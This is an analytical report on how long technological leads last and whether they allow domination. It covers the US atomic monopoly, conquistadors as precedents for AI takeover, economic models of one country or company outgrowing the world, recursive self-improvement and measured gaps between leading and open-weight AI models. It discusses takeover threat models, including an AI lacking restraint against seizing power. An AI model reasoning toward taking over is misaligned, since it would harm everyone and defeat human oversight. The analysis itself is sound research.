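The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Sandberg's conditions for a dominant technology are that it is unstoppable and that its owner can block rivals and is willing to dominate. The American monopoly fell well short of all three.

The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later, and 50 in 1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee under the American general Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. But it did not think this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

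The United States also could not prevent a rival bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Americans found out a few days later, when one of their aircraft picked up radioactive dust.

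American leaders were also unwilling to use the monopoly for conquest. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept. President Truman made no such threat, and Stalin evidently didn't expect one, since he blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the Americans had the bomb.

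Bostrom warned against relying on similar restraint from a superintelligent AI. Human leaders have to worry about voters, allies and their own officials, and they may not think world domination is worth a large risk of disaster. An AI might have none of these reasons to hold back. People who control an obedient AI would have some of these reasons, but they might need far fewer officials and soldiers to agree with their plans.

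The American lead lasted only four years at the 1940s pace of progress, so the case doesn't refute Kokotajlo's claim about 30-year leads. By 1975 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear warheads and missiles that could reach Moscow in half an hour. If it had had that arsenal in 1945, while every other country still had 1945 technology, it could probably have forced any of them to stop work on a bomb. Its actual monopoly shows that being the first to make a weapon is of limited use until a country can make and deliver enough of them.

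### Cortés and Pizarro

Small groups have sometimes taken over much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that a moderate lead in technology, combined with more experience of conquest and skilful diplomacy, might be enough for an AI to take over, even without a large share of the world economy.

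Kokotajlo added Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal in the early sixteenth century, to answer the objection that European diseases explain much of the Spanish success in the Americas. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with smallpox, so the Portuguese had no similar help from disease.

Many historians put less weight on the skill of the conquerors. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that the Spaniards could not have succeeded without disease and divisions among the native peoples, and he ranks steel weapons third among the causes. Events in Mexico support him. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, despite Spanish steel, guns and horses. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés returned in 1521,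 he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

Pizarro arrived at a similarly lucky moment. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, which broke out after their father died, possibly in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, then fought on the Spanish side.

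The historian Camilla Townsend, by contrast, argues that the Aztecs lost mainly because the Spaniards had better technology, including ships that could keep bringing more men, horses and weapons. This technological lead also helps to explain why so many local peoples chose to ally with the Spaniards.

Albuquerque's successes show that disease isn't always necessary, but his conquests were much smaller. He took ports that the Portuguese could supply and defend from the sea, and Portugal never conquered the large empires inland. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Looking only at successful conquerors makes conquest seem easier than it was. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and much the same technology as Cortés, and only four members of his expedition are known to have survived.

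These cases give little support to the idea that a few people with a moderate lead can usually defeat everyone else. They do show that a leader doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined if some of the others will fight for it. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to help Cortés, who offered them a chance to destroy an empire that had threatened them for decades. In return, the Spanish crown let them keep their local government and gave them privileges, but they ended up subjects of the same king as the Aztecs.

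## Models of 2025 in which one country or company outgrows the world

A country whose economy grew fast enough could become most of the world economy without conquering anyone, while everyone else carried on as before. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and said he held his conclusions lightly. He measured the gap in ability between countries by economic output, and deliberately left aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

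### When larger economies grow faster

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and while they grow at the same rate, the capability ratio between them stays the same. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do all mental and physical work. An economy with AGI could spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more chips and robots. He thinks this loop would make the growth rate itself rise, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. His example uses a hyperbolic equation:

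Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size and t is time. The equation follows from assuming that the percentage growth rate is a constant, k, times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose k is 0.1, time is in years, and the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.5.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Capability ratio |
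|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 0.67 | 6.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 100% | 0.91 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000% | 0.99 | 9.9% | 101 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 2. Here the leader's share of combined output rises from two thirds to more than 99 percent. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so something must interrupt the growth before then.

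The follower always stays exactly ten years behind the leader, however, reaching an output of 1 in year 10 and 2 in year 15. If growth stopped accelerating at 20 percent a year, the leader's output would settle at about 7.4 times the follower's once the follower had reached that rate too. For the leader to end up with 99 percent of the total, growth would have to reach about 46 percent a year, doubling output every year and a half. Davidson similarly concludes that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to dwarf the rest. He finds it plausible that output could eventually double in weeks.

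Making growth depend on size alone is odd. India's economy is much larger than Singapore's, but Singapore's grew faster for most of the last sixty years. The equation also implies that splitting a country in two would halve the growth rate of each part. That makes sense only if each part has to rely on its own ideas and materials, but real countries trade with each other.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

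If countries trade freely, growth depends more on the size of the trading bloc than on the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got AGI at once, the others could trade among themselves, and their combined economy, three times the size of America's, would outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output or belong to a bloc that does.

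Davidson thinks a lead in AI could be enough for the United States to outgrow the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take America's share to about 70 percent. Multiplying America's 25 percent share by eight would give more than 100 percent, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America 73 percent of the total. Britain never came close to half of world output, and the United States had overtaken it before 1900.

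Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, which is true at market exchange rates. After adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, the International Monetary Fund's group of advanced economies produces about 40 percent. The adjusted figure arguably better indicates how many robots and power stations a bloc could build.

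No country is self-sufficient, either. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what these companies know. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and once its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. He thinks it more likely that the leader would separate gradually, or get good terms in a trade deal because it could walk away.

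This reply works only if the break reduces both sides' output by about the same proportion. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses one third of its own. The leader would then produce 20 percent of the original world total and the others about 27 percent, so its share would fall to 43 percent and it could no longer outgrow them. A country that has specialised in AI and buys its machines abroad might well be the more dependent side.

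### Copying

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. His more recent example is o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 with a graph showing that its results improved the longer it worked. Even the announcement made similar models easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Customers can also train a model on the answers of one they pay to use, and a company that sells millions of robots can't stop competitors from taking one apart.

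American companies would have strong reasons to sell AI services abroad. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to make robots with the machines they already have. If several AI companies compete for the job, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation.

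To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales and accept a lower national income in return for a larger share of world income. Davidson doubts that a country with competing firms and a commitment to free trade would do that. He thinks it more likely if a small group seized power, or if America and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended their existing limits on chip exports. So the argument holds only for a leader that has over half of world output, accepts a temporary loss and makes a determined effort to stop copying.

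The last objection Davidson considers is that the winning group could later exclude some of its own members. Suppose 100 people hold equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and the winning group could keep shrinking to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to start the process. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply assumes that the government stays stronger than the people who own the machines.

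### Sunlight and space

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. An economy that captured all of the sun's energy, and had enough raw materials, could produce a billion times more. That is about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling a year or seven months at one a week.

Expanding into space wouldn't necessarily make the shares more unequal. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the sunlight, especially if the others saw that losing the race into space would leave them at its mercy. Davidson doesn't know whether arriving first would let the leading country take nearly everything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it would be of little use if nobody could stand up to the leading country.

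Space matters more for how long a gap lasts. A ceiling on technology would normally make a gap in ability temporary, because followers could eventually reach it too. But if the leader had 90 percent of world output when it divided up the solar system, it could keep 90 percent of the energy even after everyone had the same technology. The followers could then never close the gap in ability or power, because research would not give them more sunlight.

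### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could do this. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get, for example, by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then have nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. But production also needs machines, buildings and vehicles, and he estimates that the world's stock of these is worth about $400 trillion. No company could buy even a hundredth of that in a year, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

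He generously supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, his own estimate for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Nine months would still be about enough to reach $512 trillion if the doubling time started at 2.4 months and halved over every three doublings.

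Davidson later decided that the nine months should begin later, when the company's AI has finished improving its own software and is much better at designing robots. In the version he now finds most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and robots whose number doubles in a month at first and faster later. It would need between 10 and 11 doublings in those six months, or one every 17 days on average. He would still bet against this happening, but finds it more plausible than he did at first.

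A company would be better than a country at refusing sales that help its competitors, because it has one management. But it would also have to keep its government from using courts, taxes or the army to stop it, and the government would see the company acquiring more industry than the rest of the world.

### What a six-month lead would be worth

Daniel Kokotajlo thought Davidson had overstated the strength of diffusion. He repeated his earlier argument that AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up leaks, and extended it to copying products. He argued that a new product would be obsolete by the time rivals understood it.

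Davidson answered that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, because both kinds of engineer would have AI to help, and one who can examine a finished robot has more information than one starting from scratch. It turned out that Kokotajlo was imagining followers with no comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining followers who could buy American AI or use a Chinese system a few months behind.

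That left the question of how much worse an AI six months behind would be. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, a project six months behind hasn't yet matched the best human researchers when the leader's research is running at 100 times the normal speed. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead at that stage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that Germany, using Chinese AI, might then be unable to copy American products in time. But he expected software progress to slow eventually, leaving everyone with about equally good AI. Germany could still catch up if factories took many more years to transform. Kokotajlo expected factories to change so quickly that the leader would have more than half of the useful economy by then.

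He also claimed that even a small country could outgrow the world from a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Six months at 100 times the normal speed equals 50 years of progress, and he asked readers to imagine Israel fighting the United States of 50 years earlier. The United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal by then, so fighting it would still be unwise. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point to Davidson about economic growth. America's economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet America can't dictate to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but thought a large enough technological lead would eventually let the leader destroy those weapons before anyone could use them.

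The figure of 50 years also applies only to designs. To build anything, the leader would need other people's factories, and their owners could ask for a share. Davidson thought ASML would be in a strong position, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company instead. Some of its secrets are in its employees' heads and on machines with no internet connection. Kokotajlo suggested the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson expected the last option to take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of the suppliers' output.

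Firms such as ASML can bargain with the leader because its lead is short and they can wait for a rival to catch up. If the leader could sabotage its rivals for several years, ASML would lose that option. Davidson called this Kokotajlo's best argument. Governments could also bargain, by taxing the factories on their land. Kokotajlo doubted that the money would help them, because a leader that wanted to settle space itself wouldn't sell anyone else the means to settle it.

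### How fast software could improve itself

All of this depends on growth continuing to accelerate for long enough. In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software. They gave about a 60 percent chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

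Their estimate relies heavily on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, which they put at about 1.2. Suppose that better software lets the company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. If r is 0.9, each takes about 8 percent more time, and progress gradually slows. The historical data are too rough to distinguish reliably between these two values.

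David Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find doesn't refute this kind of model, because r already includes it. His other objections to rapid growth are harder for the model to account for. Any step that nobody has managed to speed up limits the pace of the whole process, and chips can't keep shrinking forever. He also observed that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear progress, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

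Newer figures fit that last observation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, rises by about 4.5 points each time computing power doubles. That looks like Thorstad's linear progress, but nobody knows how large an improvement one point represents. If each point made AI researchers a fixed percentage more productive, linear progress on the index would mean exponential progress in research.

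### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out what a point would have to be worth. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. In their model, that happens when

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

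The return to research is essentially r, which the paper sets to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The index gains 6.5 points when computing power or software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. So each point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

For a rough comparison, they looked at Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped programmers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop would be a little under 60 percent as strong as it needs to be. Reaching the threshold would have required AI to make research around ten times as productive over the same period.

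The true figure is probably lower. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also depends on more than human work. But an average over 16 points may understate the most recent gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

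In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's nine authors called the calculation very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If the loop is below the threshold, the speed-up would fade if companies stopped adding chips and people, but progress can still be fast because they keep adding both.

### What could hold the loop back

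The most common objection to a software explosion is that researchers need computing power for experiments. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinkers would only double its speed. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models it released. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for extra computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

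Good ideas may also need bigger computers to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the computing power used for training. If T is fixed at 10, capability rises with A until it reaches 100, after which better algorithms can't raise it further. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this limit. But that may be because companies were building ever larger models and looked for ideas that suited them.

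A shortage of computing power would slow the leader but wouldn't necessarily help its followers, because they need chips too. If chips are the limit, whoever owns the most leads, and a small laboratory could not pull ahead through clever software alone.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that research can be hard to divide. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they know what to try next. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work. Unless methods of coordinating them improve as fast as their number grows, the explosion will be slower and may never happen. Nobody has measured whether the methods would keep up, though Trammell suggests giving ever larger teams of AI agents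 the same problem and seeing when the extra agents stop helping.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar argument from experience with language models. As a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem, it gets more repeated work, so progress over the next few years may be closer to linear than explosive.

Trammell also mentions that human researchers sometimes leave to start a competing company and take what they know with them, but AI researchers presumably wouldn't. Automating a laboratory could therefore help a leader by slowing the spread of its knowledge, even if it didn't produce an explosion.

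### From software to factories

A software explosion could leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then have extraordinarily good programmers but no better way to build a power station, so it wouldn't outgrow other companies or countries.

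Other economists expect growth to spread, provided that AI takes over enough of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the effect of extra output funding extra research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, explosive growth leads to a singularity within six years. The two papers, both of which Basil Halperin worked on, don't contradict each other, because Cunningham's calculation concerns the help that AI gives researchers today, while the simulation starts from software research that needs no humans.

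Factories may even be the more reliable source of fast growth. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, conclude that machines able to produce more machines would raise growth dramatically by themselves, while automating research alone might not. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what industries buy from one another to estimate that physical output could then double about once a year. At that rate, a leader ten years ahead would produce about 1,000 times as much as the follower, while a leader six months ahead would produce only 1.4 times as much.

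Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also needed better chips and many more chip factories would involve firms in many countries. The software version is the most likely route to a spike, but it also depends most on a feedback loop that seems too weak at present.

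A country could also lead in AI but fall behind in industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build robots and factories, where it might have a structural advantage. China already accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing, well ahead of the United States. If China were only a few months behind in AI when factories began to build more factories, the American lead in software might not last long enough to matter.

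## The measured gap between leading AI laboratories and everyone else, 2023 to 2026

It has become easier since 2023 to measure how long a lead in AI lasts, because laboratories keep releasing models and outsiders keep testing them. Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone with enough hardware can run, so they show roughly how long a capability stays exclusive to the companies that had it first.

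### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and identified the last date on which the best closed model scored no higher.

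Kimi K2.6, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5, so Kimi was five months behind at release.

Epoch's average is shorter than that because the scores are uncertain and its test for catching up is lenient. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The difference in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement.

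A newer measurement is more favourable to open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is always shortest on the day a good open model is released, and it then grows daily until the next one. Epoch's daily average includes the days between releases.

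The lag isn't clearly shrinking. Epoch found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lags on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin gave this projection little weight because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure was 93 days.

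The gap might widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could soon trail by up to nine months. The American government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American laboratories are trying to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The best open model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was already 177 days behind in December, so if Chinese companies fell back or stopped publishing their weights, everyone who relies on open models would fall back too.

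That dependence matters because followers who rely on published models aren't closing the gap by their own efforts. A firm in Nairobi that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro has an advanced model because Moonshot chose to publish it. This is better than a subscription because Moonshot can't take the model back, but it can decide not to publish the next one. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but sells the larger Qwen 4 model only as an online service.

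### Why the test matters

How far behind a model appears can depend heavily on the test. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's index when it was released in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that the same model had only matched GPT-4, which was then more than a year old.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch's researchers think makers of open models may do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers sometimes run open models through outside providers to keep their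 questions secret, and those providers' versions can be worse than the original.

Computer hacking is a useful case because governments test it carefully and it gives whoever can do it real power over other people. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* identifies GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model at the time. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten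 months.

AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than their results suggest. Still, an attack that requires many steps is closer to what a real hacker does, and other results support the longer lag. A summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a very different benchmark, which tests whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

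All these figures count only levels that followers have already reached, so a lag of four months doesn't mean that followers will match today's best model four months from now. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out in June but matched models from February, before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest levels of a test of attacking the Chrome browser.

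### Changes at the top and falling prices

The leading laboratories have not been able to stay ahead of each other for long either. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the typical one stayed there for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model has led for as long as 100 days.

This is good evidence against one model pulling away from the rest, but weaker evidence against one company doing so, because a company's new model can take first place from its old one. By Epoch's dates, three of the six longest leads, those of o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5, ended on the day OpenAI released its own next model. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

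In late 2026 several American companies were roughly level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best open model was well behind them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it tied with its main rivals at 62. Tom's Hardware gives Fable 5.2's highest score as 65 and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, as 47.

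Prices have fallen quickly once a second company has reached the same level. AISI compared the cost of using two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well on the short hacking tasks, cost 28 cents, about 45 times less at advertised prices. Even the newest models are often cheap to try. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, advertised GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 as available for $20 a month.

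Cheap models from labs behind the leaders used to be less useful than their benchmark scores implied. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. If they're right, models that catch up on benchmarks have started to catch up in the market too.

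### Capabilities that companies withhold

Subscribers don't get everything a company's best model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so nobody else could use its hacking skills or any of its other abilities. In June it offered its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it restricts only the one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra widely in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use those functions.

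The later arrangements leave the public much less far behind in overall AI ability. A chemist or a lawyer may lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. But the gap remains wide in the ability most useful for attacking or defending other people's computers, which is closely connected to power. The companies still decide who gets it.

Restricted models also distort the measurements. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the highest score on its index, 60, but noted that the model was unavailable at the time. The best available model scored 56, and the best open models scored 44. The lead over open models was therefore 16 points, or 12 if only available models are counted.

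There is a strong case for withholding hacking skills. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. That time may be short. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and performed competitively on structured hacking tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses.

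Models that are months behind can already do harm. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack flaws in the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Sandberg wondered in 1998 whether the have-nots would be able to hurt the haves, and this evidence suggests they can, at least for now.

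### What happens before release

Public comparisons start the clock when a company releases a model, but the company itself can use the model earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For an outsider trying to judge the real lead, the correction is simple:

real lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If Anthropic had used a model internally for two months before release and Moonshot had used its own for two weeks, a public lag of 93 days would be a real lag of about 140 days. Nobody outside the companies knows how long these delays were. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge that laboratories may have better private models than the ones people can test.

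Published results sometimes reveal that a laboratory has an unreleased model. The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had produced them with unreleased Claude models. One paper describes a method that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher who saw the work before publication, as saying the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude".

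Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical attack on widely used systems and failed. It had shared the findings with outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing them, while other people spent weeks speculating about what it had found. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, complains in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* that there was little reason for so much secrecy because the result was harmless. But there was a reason before anyone had checked, since if the attack had worked, one company could have read other people's secrets, and everyone else would have depended on that company to warn them.

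An internal lead becomes much more dangerous if the model helps build the next one. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. "Led" means that Claude directed the work while people supervised. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures need caution, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

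Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is compatible with the earlier finding. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time and now takes none. The other 74 percent still takes as long as before, so the laboratory moves 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude can also speed up work that people lead, so 1.35 isn't a strict limit, but a gain that small would fit the estimates that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

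A leading company may also choose to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days that separated the best open model from the closed frontier. But other leading companies get most of the benefit if they don't wait too.

### Computing power

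Followers can download a model's weights, but they still need chips to run it. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, and says this translates into a lead of about seven months in model capabilities. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Seven months is a surprisingly small lead for ten times the computing power. Chinese companies have probably needed much less computing power because they learned from what American ones published or sold, and found more efficient methods. But a tenfold advantage would matter much more if AI did most of the research. If two countries had identical models but one had a tenth as many chips, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, and publishing the weights would not change that.

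The gap in chips could also last longer than the gap in models. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Rubin chip can do about 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at the low precision companies often use to run models. Huawei could partly make up for this by producing more chips, but making and running them would take more factories and more electricity.

Most countries have much less AI computing power than China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 machines and found that about 75 percent of their total performance was in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent everywhere else. Companies owned 80 percent of the total performance, up from 40 percent in 2019. The data cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, but a university or small country that wanted to train a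 leading model by itself would clearly have to buy a very large amount of hardware first.

### What a four-month lag is worth

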